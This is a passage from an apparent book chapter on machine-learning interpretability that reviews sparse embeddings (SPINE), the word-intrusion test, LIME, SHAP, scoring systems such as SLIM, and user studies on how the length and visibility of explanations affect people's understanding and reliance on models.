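One remedy for embeddings whose coordinates have no meaning is to look for coordinates that do. The least disruptive method is to rotate the embeddings, because rotation does not change any similarity between words. Zobnin rotated Russian word embeddings using singular value decomposition, which orders directions by how much of the variation in the data they capture. This made some coordinates, though not all, more meaningful and more stable when the model was retrained.

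A more ambitious approach requires the new coordinates to be sparse and non-negative. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) justifies this with psychological studies in which people listed the properties of everyday things. People typically gave a few characteristic properties and left out properties the thing lacked. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its large bridges and erratic weather, but not that it lacks the Statue of Liberty.

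These requirements also prevent free rotation, because only a few orientations of a set of embeddings preserve both the many zeros and the absence of negative values. For example, turning (2, 0) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41), which has no zeros, and turning (0, 2) by the same angle gives (−1.41, 1.41), which has a negative number.

In 2012, Brian Murphy and his colleagues used this idea to make non-negative sparse embeddings by factorising a table of how often words occur together. In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and his colleagues used an L1 penalty to make existing embeddings sparse. SPINE also starts from existing embeddings, but it uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to convert its input into another form and then reconstruct the input from that form. Researchers later used the same kind of network to study the internal activity of much larger models.

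Subramanian and colleagues trained SPINE to convert GloVe and word2vec embeddings of 300 coordinates into embeddings of 1,000 coordinates, each between 0 and 1. Training minimised the sum of three terms. The first was the error in reconstructing the original embedding. The second penalised any coordinate whose average value over all words was above 0.15. This is not enough to make the embeddings sparse, because a coordinate could avoid the penalty by having a value of 0.15 for every word. The third term therefore added z(1 − z) for each value z. This is zero when z is 0 or 1 and greatest when z is 0.5, so it pushes values towards 0 or 1.

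The researchers also tried a plain L1 penalty and found it less effective. This penalty depends only on total activity, so it is the same whether one coordinate is off for every word or two coordinates are each off for half of the words. The coordinates distinguish between words only in the second case.

The converted coordinates look much more readable. In the original GloVe embeddings, one of the strongest coordinates for "mathematics" had its largest values for "robes", "tito", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses". After conversion, one of the strongest coordinates for the same word had its largest values for "mathematical", "equations", "theory" and "quantum". The word "remote" had separate coordinates for villages, for rugged landscapes and for buttons and keyboards. A few good examples are weak evidence, though, because a researcher can find some in almost any set of 1,000 coordinates.

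### The word-intrusion test

In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues devised a test that replaces such impressions with a score. They were studying topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a collection of documents into overlapping themes. For each topic, they took the five most probable words and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. They shuffled the six words and asked people to find the one that didn't belong. The score is the share of people who find the intruder. Most people quickly pick out "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but they can only guess when shown car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire.

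Chang and colleagues compared three types of topic model on articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia, with eight people answering each question. The type that was usually best at predicting the words of unseen documents had the least coherent topics on this test. They suggest the test itself as one reason, because this model learns which topics go together and the intruder may therefore have come from a closely related topic. The scores also depend on what the participants know. The researchers removed proper nouns after the questions in early trials required too much encyclopaedic knowledge.

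Subramanian and colleagues adapted the test to embeddings. They showed paid online workers the four words with the highest values on a coordinate and one intruder, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They tested 300 coordinates of each embedding, asked three workers each question, and took the majority answer.

| Starting embedding | Original coordinates | Method of Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
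|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| word2vec | 26.1% | 41.8% | 74.8% |

With 300 questions, guessing alone could easily produce the 23% for GloVe, so there is no good evidence that its coordinates meant anything to the workers. At least two of the three workers chose the same word in 76% of the GloVe questions, but the majority answer was right in only 23%. A majority therefore chose the same wrong word in more than half of the questions, compared with about 42% if they had been guessing. People apparently see some patterns in lists that have none, which is a reason not to trust the name a developer gives a coordinate after looking at its top words.

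SPINE's advantage over the original embeddings is too large to be due to chance. Its advantage over the earlier sparse method is harder to judge, because the researchers tuned SPINE with an automatic measure of coherence that correlates with human judgments, but ran the other method with the recommended settings, which its creators had chosen for a different purpose.

Making coordinates more readable did not always reduce accuracy. SPINE vectors built from GloVe did better than the original embedding on six of seven language tasks, including question classification (88.2% against 82.8%). Those built from word2vec did better on three and worse on four. Both versions were worse than the originals at matching human ratings of word similarity. SPINE also had 1,000 coordinates in these comparisons, while the original embeddings had 300. Reducing SPINE to 500 made its coordinates less coherent.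 Using 2,000 or more made them more coherent but severely hurt performance on the tasks. In the extreme case, each word would have its own coordinate, which is as readable as a coordinate can be, but this would bring back the bag-of-words model and its thousands of weights.

The word-intrusion test also covers only a small part of each coordinate. An average value of 0.15 over the 15,000 training words allows a coordinate to be fully on for 2,250 of them, and the test shows four. The other 2,246 might not fit the same theme. The workers also did not try to explain or predict a model's output. The test therefore measures whether a coordinate has a recognisable theme, but not whether that theme helps anyone understand a prediction.

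The number of coordinates is also still a problem. Under the same average, each word could have 150 of its 1,000 coordinates fully on. To classify a sentence, Subramanian and colleagues averaged the embeddings of its words. If each of 20 words had 150 random coordinates on, about 960 of the 1,000 would be non-zero in the averaged embedding. The real number would be lower because related words share coordinates, but a reader could still face hundreds of named contributions to the classification of a single sentence.

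## Fitting a short explanation over understandable components

LIME, the method behind the doctor's short list of symptoms, leaves the model's own features as they are, whereas SPINE is meant to make them readable. LIME removes familiar components from the input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a linear model with only a few weights to the results.

### How LIME works

For example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a model's prediction for the sentence "This is not bad". The model takes sentence embeddings as input, and the components of the explanation are the four words.

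LIME starts with two descriptions of the same input. The first, x, is the one the model uses, in this case an embedding. The second, x′, has a 1 for every component that is present, so for these four words it is (1, 1, 1, 1).

LIME then creates altered versions of the sentence by switching components off. It chooses at random how many words to keep and which ones. If it drops "bad", the new list z′ is (1, 1, 1, 0). The model can't take this list as input, so LIME maps it back to an ordinary input z, the embedding of "This is not". For an image, the components are regions of similar pixels, and LIME paints the missing ones grey. LIME then runs the model on z and records the output, f(z).

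A four-word text has only 16 possible versions, but a 200-word text has more than 10⁶⁰, so LIME has to use a sample. In one set of experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 versions for each explanation.

Versions that resemble the original count for more. LIME gives each one a weight,

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a measure of distance and σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. For text, D can be the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. If σ is 0.25 and D compares the lists of ones and zeros, a version with one of the four words missing gets a weight of 0.75. With two words missing the weight is 0.25, and with three missing it is 0.02.

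Finally, LIME fits a surrogate model g to the recorded outputs. The general objective is

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

This means that the explanation ξ(x) is whichever surrogate makes the sum of two quantities smallest. L measures how badly g matches the model f near x, and Ω(g) measures how complex g is. For linear explanations, L is the weighted squared loss:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

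Ω(g) is zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite if it has more, so no gain in fidelity can make up for exceeding K.

Finding the best K components exactly is rarely practical. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words from 100. LIME therefore chooses them with the Lasso, a linear model with an L1 penalty. A strong enough penalty makes every weight zero, so LIME relaxes it until K words have non-zero weights. It then refits their weights without the penalty, which would otherwise make them too small.

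Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that K could depend on how much the user can handle, but they used constant values and left the question to future work. They chose K = 10 for images and for most of their experiments, and K = 6 for one test with people. They did not base either number on a measurement of what readers could understand.

### Why "not" and "bad" need a joint component

Some invented scores show how LIME can give both "not" and "bad" a positive weight when only their combination is positive. Suppose that "This is" always stays in the sentence and that the model gives these scores:

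| Words present | Model's score | Linear explanation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| "not" only | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.225 |
| "bad" only | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.225 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.225 |

Adding "not" lowers the score by 0.10 if "bad" is absent and raises it by 0.80 if "bad" is present. If all four cases count equally, the linear fit with the smallest total squared error gives "not" the average of these effects, +0.35. Adding "bad" changes the score by −0.40 without "not" and by +0.50 with it, so its weight is +0.05. With a bias of 0.275, this fit is off by 0.225 in every case.

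Giving more weight to nearby cases makes "bad" look even more positive. If the full sentence gets a weight of 1, the versions with one word missing get 0.5, and the version with both missing gets 0.25, the fit becomes +0.5 for "not" and +0.2 for "bad". Deleting "bad" from this sentence lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.40, so the word does support the prediction here. The +0.2 is misleading only if a reader takes it as the effect "bad" generally has on the model's predictions.

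Adding a component for the phrase "not bad", which is 1 only when both words are present, removes the error completely. The explanation for the full sentence becomes:

0.50 (baseline) − 0.10 ("not") − 0.40 ("bad") + 0.90 ("not bad") = 0.90

The same numbers reproduce the other three cases. The reader has one more item to read, but can now see that "bad" counts against a positive rating and that the phrase reverses this.

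In a longer text, it is hard to find the combinations that matter. A document with 200 different words has 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. *SPEX* (2025) looks for a small number of important combinations by hiding parts of the input to a language model. In one test, people had marked the sentences needed to answer each question, at most three per question. SPEX recovered the marked combinations more often than the other methods that look for interactions. It can handle about 1,000 components, but it needs tens of thousands of queries to the model.

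Important combinations usually contain smaller ones that also matter, so a search can use this pattern to find them with less computation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) does this and reports finding components that influence the output over 20% more than those chosen by methods that score each component separately. Readers still have to understand the combinations such a search finds, and Halford's participants already had trouble with four interacting variables.

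### SHAP and explanations without a length limit

SHAP, another widely used method, also describes the input as a list of components that are present or absent. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, base it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Each component's score is how much the output changes when that component is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the components one at a time.

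In the example, "not" changes the score by −0.10 if it comes first and by +0.80 if it comes second, so its contribution is +0.35. The contribution of "bad" is +0.05. These match the weights in the equally weighted fit, but SHAP starts from the score with neither word present, 0.50, so the total is exactly 0.90. In exchange, using these numbers to predict the score with only one of the words present gives an error of 0.45, twice as large as before. (This treats an absent word as deleted. SHAP's formal definition replaces it with an average over the values it might have had.)

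Lundberg and Lee prove that only one additive explanation has these three properties: the contributions add up to the model's output, absent components contribute nothing, and a component's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the component matters more. They also show that LIME's objective gives this explanation with a particular weighting of the samples and Ω(g) set to 0.

With Ω(g) at 0, nothing limits the length, and a complaint with 200 different words can have 200 contributions.

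*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) limits the number of non-zero weights and requires the explanation to match the model's output for the input it explains. In the invented example, the best linear explanation that gives exactly 0.90 for the full sentence is off by 0.30 on each of the other three cases. Its total squared error is 0.27, compared with 0.20 for the unrestricted fit.

The same comparison can make LIME look more faithful than it is. Across the paper's tasks, LIME's advantage in fidelity was largest where its explanation was furthest from the model's actual output for the input (correlation 0.92), and the advantage disappeared when that gap closed. A doctor who reads a list of symptoms adding up to 0.68, when the model gave the patient 0.90, may reasonably care more about this gap than about the average error over thousands of altered records.

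### When the components miss the reason

Some predictions can't be explained with the chosen components, however many are used. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". If the components are regions of the image, LIME can grey out the sky or a face, but the rest of the photograph will still be sepia. Drawing the regions differently doesn't help, because the tone is spread across the whole picture. To explain the prediction, someone has to think of adding a component for colour tone.

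A surrogate can have a good fidelity score without explaining the prediction. Suppose the model's score stays near 0.95 until almost the whole picture is grey. A surrogate with a bias of 0.95 and all its weights at zero would match the model's score on nearly every altered image, but it would not identify any part of the picture as a reason for the prediction.

Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018), in *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, found a similar problem in experiments with handwritten digits and film reviews. They added random noise to the components LIME used but left the networks' inputs unchanged. LIME's explanations still matched the networks' decisions almost perfectly, even when the components were very noisy, and they matched well when the researchers removed components at random. Fidelity alone therefore can't show that the components are the right ones.

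Their alternative is a network that uses the explanation to make its predictions. One part reads the raw input and produces the weights of a linear model, which makes the prediction from the understandable components. When those components were noisy, the network's accuracy fell, so a developer would notice the problem. With good components, its error rate was 0.76% on digits, compared with 0.75% for an ordinary network, and 6.9% on film reviews, compared with 13.2%.

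In a third task, the network used satellite images to choose between two linear models of poverty in Uganda. It mostly used one in cities and the other in rural areas, and the two gave different weights to survey answers such as the reliability of the water source. A reader can inspect both models, but a deep network still selects which one applies.

### What people could do with LIME's explanations

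LIME's clearest practical success was exposing a flaw in a text classifier that looked accurate. The classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the messages that Ribeiro and colleagues had held back for testing. But LIME's explanation of one prediction showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group, so the classifier had learned to associate a header word with atheism.

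To measure how well the classifier would do elsewhere, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. Its accuracy fell to 57.3%. They then removed many of the misleading words by hand and trained a second version. This version scored 69.0% on the web pages but only 88.6% on the original test messages, so anyone relying on test accuracy would have chosen the first classifier, even though it did worse on the web pages.

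In the first experiment, online workers with basic knowledge of religion compared the two classifiers. They saw six messages with six highlighted words for each classifier and chose the one they thought would do better in the real world. The researchers compared LIME with a simpler method that removed the most influential words until the prediction changed. They also compared choosing the messages at random with choosing them by a procedure that covers many important words without repetition. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants.

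Participants usually chose the better classifier in all four conditions. LIME did better than the simpler method, and the careful choice of messages helped considerably. The experiment had no group that saw the messages without explanations, so it can't show how much the highlighted words contributed.

In the second experiment, researchers asked online workers to improve the worse classifier. The workers looked at ten messages with ten highlighted words each and marked words that the classifier should not use. Ten people took part in the first round, and the researchers trained a new classifier for each of them. Five new people then worked on each of those classifiers, which produced 50 more, and a third round run the same way produced 250.

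Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers had never seen those pages and had no training in machine learning. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average. The workers removed about 200 words in total when the messages were chosen carefully, compared with 157 when the messages were random. Of the 200 words, 174 were each marked by at least half of the workers, so the workers largely agreed on what was irrelevant.

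The third experiment used a deliberately bad image classifier. The researchers trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognise snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. In one, the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf. The students saw the predictions first without explanations and then with explanations that highlighted the important regions.

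| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, although some students might have noticed the snow on a second look at the same photographs anyway. In all three experiments, the fault was also easy to name once people saw the right components, since "Posting", for example, obviously has nothing to do with God. The experiments show that short explanations can reveal this kind of fault, but they didn't test whether people could predict the classifier's output on new inputs, or whether K = 6 or K = 10 was a good length.

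### Depth, rules and points

The number of non-zero weights is only one way to measure complexity. For a decision tree, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using the depth, the largest number of tests the tree can apply to one case. For a set of rules, the usual measure is the number of rules, but this doesn't account for their length. A single rule such as "if the patient has a fever, a headache and no vaccination, predict flu" has three conditions to check.

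Another option is to limit the arithmetic. Doctors already use scoring systems, in which they add or subtract a few small whole numbers. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (Ustun and Rudin, 2015) presents a method called SLIM that learns these systems directly from data. SLIM minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty, C₀, for each feature it uses. C₀ is therefore the largest loss of accuracy allowed for removing one feature.

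Ustun and Rudin worked with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital to screen patients for sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. The data covered 1,922 patients and 33 yes-or-no features. The doctors wanted at most five features so that colleagues could understand the system quickly. They also limited false alarms to 20% and required the points to agree with medical knowledge. High blood pressure, for instance, could not lower the score. SLIM produced this system:

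| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | +4 |
| High blood pressure | +4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | +2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | +2 more |
| Female | −6 |
| Starting value | −1 |

The system predicts apnea when the total is above zero. A 65-year-old man with a body mass index of 32 and normal blood pressure scores 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. A woman with the same values scores −1. The system's five features cover only four ideas, since two concern body mass index.

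In repeated tests on patients held back from training, SLIM detected 61.4% of apnea cases with a false alarm rate of 20.9%. Ridge regression, a linear model with an L2 penalty, detected 66.0% with a similar false alarm rate, but it used 30 features. With 25 fewer features, SLIM's detection rate was about five percentage points lower.

The Lasso did much worse under the same restrictions. Its best acceptable model detected only 29.3% of cases, though with fewer false alarms. It needed at least eight features to detect as many cases as SLIM. LIME uses the Lasso to choose its K components, so it may miss a better set of the same size.

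Counting features also treats a straight line and a complicated curve as equally simple. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) introduces a measure for explanations made of graphs. It starts with generalised additive models, which fit a separate curve for each feature and add up the results. A curve of house prices against the age of the house might rise, fall and rise again. Each rise or fall counts as one visual chunk, so this curve has three.

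COGAM simplifies such a model by removing weak features, smoothing curves and replacing nearly straight lines with single marks on a shared scale. To find out how much effort each element required, the researchers timed 305 people as they studied and memorised different sets of graphs. A straight line in its own graph added more reading time than a mark on the shared scale. The number and type of elements, together with participants' age and memory performance, explained about a third of the variation in reading time.

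The main test compared COGAM with a full set of curves and with a short linear model, all predicting house prices in Boston. Of 1,858 people who attempted the survey, 398 passed a graph-reading test, although the group sizes in the paper add up to only 381. Each participant studied one explanation and reproduced parts of it from memory. Then, with the explanation visible again, they answered questions such as how much the price would change if one factor rose by a certain amount.

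Participants read COGAM faster than the full curves and remembered it better. COGAM and the linear model did not differ significantly on either measure. But on the questions about changes, people made the smallest errors with the full curves, larger ones with COGAM and the largest with the linear model. One participant complained that the multipliers left too much of the mathematics to the reader.

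Shorter explanations therefore helped when people had to remember them, and more detailed ones helped when people could look things up. Both results apply to people who are good at reading graphs, since nearly four in five who attempted the survey failed the screening test. The paper contradicts itself about which explanation people found easiest to understand, so that question remains open.

### The dispute over surrogate models

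Scoring systems avoid the problem of fidelity because the doctor sees the actual model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that models for important decisions should generally work this way. It objects to surrogates on the grounds that "Explanations must be wrong," since a surrogate that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and readers may not know which cases those are.

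Rudin adds that a surrogate can predict a model's output correctly for the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial system that American courts use to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, included race as a feature, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate could use race to predict the scores even if COMPAS didn't use it. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

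The proposed alternative for courts is a list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes. According to Rudin, it predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one mistake, compared with about 5% of forms with five entries.

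Ribeiro and colleagues had defended surrogates two years earlier, arguing that some tasks need models too complex for anyone to read, and that surrogates let a company replace its model without teaching users a new kind of explanation. In their LIME paper, they add that scoring systems with five to ten features are unsuitable for text. But they accept that the law or ethics may require exact explanations, and that a readable model may be preferable if it is just as accurate.

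The two positions are closer than they appear, because Rudin's claim that simple models usually match complex ones is mainly about tables of meaningful features, and Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision. The choice depends on whether named features predict the outcome well enough. This can vary even within medicine, as it did between the two collections of health records Hegselmann and colleagues studied.

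The COMPAS example also applies less directly to LIME. ProPublica's model described patterns in existing records, where race and criminal history vary together, whereas LIME changes the input and measures the model's response. If a model never receives a person's race, LIME has no race entry to switch off and so can't attribute the prediction to race. This protection works only when each component corresponds to a definite part of the input, and it doesn't address the objection about the 10% of cases. LIME can report how well its explanation fits each prediction, but the sepia photograph shows that an explanation may fit well without giving a reason for the prediction.

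### Choosing the length by fidelity or by reader

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested using as many words as fidelity requires instead of a fixed K, or showing an explanation only when it is accurate. The first option can produce very long lists. In the earlier example of a 200-word complaint, covering 90% of the total absolute contribution would take 166 words. For "not bad", adding more single words would not help.

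Much recent work on LIME adjusts other settings. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, describes OptiLIME, which automatically chooses the kernel width σ to balance fidelity against stability, meaning how similar the explanations are from one run to the next. Another variant, ExpLIMEable, lets users change the settings on a dashboard. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces the linear surrogate with a non-linear one and reports significantly lower error than LIME across its data sets and classifiers. The non-linear surrogate is more faithful but harder to understand, because a component no longer has one fixed weight. *Green LIME* (2025) cites the same trade-off as a reason for strictly limiting the number of coefficients.

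To compare types of explanation fairly, a study has to keep fidelity constant. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) does this in a user study of rules, weights and a mixture of the two, each in a simple and a complex version. Every explanation agrees with the AI in 90% of cases, so differences in how well people predict the AI's output can't come from differences in overall fidelity.

Other researchers propose adapting explanations to the reader. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends layered explanations that reveal more detail on request and suit the user in vocabulary and complexity. The doctor might see three symptoms first and open the rest of the list only if something looked odd. This avoids choosing one K for everyone, but the first layer still has to show enough for the doctor to notice a problem.

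*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, warns that just telling a system to be concise could remove material that helps people with an unfamiliar subject. Asking for a comprehensive explanation could produce more than they can process. It suggests breaking up the task or asking the user which part is unclear. The study only observed conversations, so it presents these as ideas for future experiments.

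Such experiments also need to distinguish understanding from memorisation. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants had to recognise when a digital assistant's explanation was wrong. A few found it easier to memorise all the correct explanations than to learn the rule behind them. There were only six possible explanations in words, so the researchers increased the number to 47.

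## Experiments on length, new terms and visible internals

Ribeiro and colleagues set LIME's explanations at six or ten components without measuring how many a reader could use. Two research programmes have since varied the size of an explanation and tested what people could do with it. One used the prices of flats in New York and also varied whether people could see the model's weights. The other used rules about aliens and also varied how many new ideas the explanation introduced.

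The effect of a model's length is hard to study because models with fewer features usually make different predictions, and those predictions may be why people behave differently with a shorter model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided this problem by keeping the predictions the same and changing only how they presented the model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States.

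### One price model shown in four ways

Participants estimated what flats on the Upper West Side had sold for. They saw eight facts about each flat: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Most of them also had the help of a linear model. The simpler version used only two of the eight facts:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

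The longer version used all eight features. The researchers kept the constant and the first two weights the same and fitted the other six around them. They then chose ordinary flats for which both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000. Some participants saw the weights of their version and others saw only its predictions, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats, where they learned the sale price after each estimate. They then worked through 12 new ones. For each new flat, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. Suppose the model predicts $1.2 million for a flat that sold for $649,000. A participant guesses that the model will say $1.1 million, and then estimates the price at $900,000. The researchers would score the answers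 like this:

| Measure | Distance between | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation error | The model's prediction and the participant's guess at it | $100,000 |
| Deviation | The model's prediction and the participant's own estimate | $300,000 |
| Prediction error | The sale price and the participant's own estimate | $251,000 |

The visible two-feature model was clearly the easiest to simulate, as the researchers had expected. The visible eight-feature model was the hardest, so people who saw all eight weights were worse at predicting the model's output than people who saw none. The researchers made this second comparison only after looking at the data, but the result held in both experiments that measured simulation. Eight multiplications are hard to do in one's head, and people who couldn't see the weights may have done better by remembering similar flats from the practice round.

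Being able to simulate the model did not make people follow it more closely. People deviated about as much from the visible two-feature model as from the hidden eight-feature model (p = 0.5, where values below 0.05 usually count as significant). The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one, but two further experiments also found no significant difference.

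Participants would have been more accurate if they had followed the model, whose average error on the ten ordinary test flats was about $180,000. Those who had the model were more accurate than those who didn't, but on average their adjustments made its predictions worse. Prediction error was highest among participants who saw all eight weights.

The second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. The results were almost the same.

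### The flat with three bathrooms

Near the end of each experiment, the researchers used two unusual flats to test whether people could tell when the model was wrong. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the flat has, so the researchers looked for small flats with too many bathrooms. They found one real example and invented the others, including an even smaller flat for the fourth experiment.

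| Flat | Two-feature prediction | Eight-feature prediction | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bedroom, 2 bathrooms, 750 sq ft | $1,190,000 | $1,099,550 | $649,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1,516,000 | $1,475,960 | None (invented) |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | $1,140,000 | $1,115,300 | None (invented) |

On these flats, a large deviation from the model's prediction is good, because it means the participant has corrected the model. For the invented flat of 726 square feet, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the prediction than people who couldn't. The gap, calculated from the published analysis of variance, was about $37,000 in the first experiment. In the second, where the model priced the flat at about $150,000, the gap was about $6,700. The effect was statistically clear but modest, at roughly 2.5% and 4.5% of the predicted price. The groups that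 had a model, visible or hidden, gave higher estimates than the group without one.

Because this flat never sold, the experiment can't show how far off anyone's estimate was. The researchers assume that a lower estimate is better, which is reasonable, since few buyers would pay $700,000 for two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat.

For the flat that did sell, people with a model came closer to the sale price than the model did, but people without one came closer still. In the first experiment, seeing the weights had no significant effect on how far people moved from the model's prediction, yet the paper reports that it greatly increased their distance from the sale price. These results are hard to reconcile, because an estimate between the predicted price and the sale price can't move towards one without moving away from the other by the same amount. In the second experiment, people who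 saw the weights did worse on both measures, but only the difference in distance from the sale price was significant.

A third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, changed the order of events. People estimated the price of all 12 flats before they heard that there was a model. They then saw its prediction for each flat and could revise their estimate. The researchers calculated the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the prediction as a share of the distance they could have moved:

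weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model. Showing the model's weights also did no detectable harm on the unusual flats this time.

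The researchers had asked for all the first estimates in advance because of a problem in a pilot study, where people gave each first estimate just before seeing the prediction for that flat. Those with the visible two-feature model made first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned the price of a bathroom from earlier flats. Learning a model's rule this way is useful if someone needs to apply it from memory, but they may also adopt the model's mistakes.

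### Distraction or persuasion

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why visible weights did harm in the first two experiments. One is overload, because people busy with the weights may not have noticed the odd combination of rooms. The other is anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay near a number the person has just considered. People who could simulate the model had just written down its overly high price, while people with hidden weights had written down a lower one, apparently because they assumed the model would adjust for the strange layout.

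The fourth experiment had 800 participants and used only the two-feature version. It removed the simulation step, so participants did not record a guess of the price the model would predict. For half of them, a red message above each unusual flat pointed out its unusual numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take these into account.

Without the message, people again corrected the model less on both invented flats if they saw the weights, so anchoring on a simulated price can't be the whole explanation. With the message, people overall moved further from the model's prediction, and the harm from visible weights was no longer significant. It almost disappeared for the 726-square-foot flat (p = 0.996), but a smaller difference may have remained for the 350-square-foot flat (p = 0.10).

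This fits the overload account but doesn't establish it. The message told people what was odd and what to do about it, which could have lowered their estimates whatever the original cause. Two weights and a constant are also within the limit of about four items that Cowan found for working memory. The visible sum may instead have persuaded people by giving an apparent reason for the high price, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each come to $1.05 million. The researchers didn't measure what participants looked at, so the experiments can't separate distraction from persuasion.

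If the weights distract people, a designer can address the problem by hiding them until someone asks. If the weights persuade people, hiding them may only delay the problem, and the reader needs a warning that the weight on bathrooms is unreliable for small flats.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend hiding the weights by default, asking people for their own estimate first, and training a second model to flag unusual cases. Flagging works for a flat with more bathrooms than bedrooms because that combination is rare. It would help less with the pneumonia model's error about asthma, because asthma is common and would not make a patient's record look unusual.

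The weights did help the researchers, who saw that the model overvalued bathrooms and invented flats to exploit this. They say that this weakness would have been harder to find if the weights had been hidden. Displaying the weights therefore helped with an auditor's task of finding faults in the model, even though it hindered a buyer's task of pricing one flat.

The experiments used only one model for one kind of decision, and some details of the design may have affected the results. People with the two-feature version could see six facts that the model ignored, so they may have thought it too crude to follow. The eight-feature version gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, to compensate for its overlap with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and a reader could easily take this for a mistake.

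### Rules about aliens

The experiments with flats compared only two lengths. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested a wider range of sizes and separated several ways an explanation can be complex. It used sets of rules written by hand to resemble what a machine-learning system might produce. Some rules described which meals an alien would like, and others which medicines would treat its symptoms. Because the aliens were imaginary, participants could not rely on what they already knew.

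One rule said that if the alien was calm, or was nodding on a sunny day, it would accept either spices or a combination of vegetables and grains. A dictionary on the screen listed the foods in each group. Participants did three tasks with such rules:

- **Simulation:** choose a meal or medicine that fits the rules.
- **Verification:** check whether a suggested one fits.
- **Counterfactual:** decide whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien were different.

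The researchers recruited 150 online workers for each of six experiments. Of these 900 people, they analysed the 367 who answered enough practice questions correctly and stayed focused on the task. Three experiments were about meals and three were about medicines. For each topic, the researchers varied the size of the rule set in one experiment, the number of intermediate ideas in another, and how often the relevant conditions appeared in the third. An intermediate idea, which they call a cognitive chunk, is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once. The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to reach a correct answer.

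| Change to the rules | Range tested | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2 to 10 lines | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more item in each recommendation | 2 or 5 items | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more intermediate idea | 1 to 5 ideas | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Giving the ideas names instead of writing them out | Named or not | 7.9 s | 13.0 s |
| One more appearance of each relevant condition | 2 to 5 times | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

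Some rule-learning methods try to stop rules from overlapping, on the theory that overlap makes readers check several lines. In these experiments the effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero, and the researchers suggest that software designers should worry more about length and new ideas.

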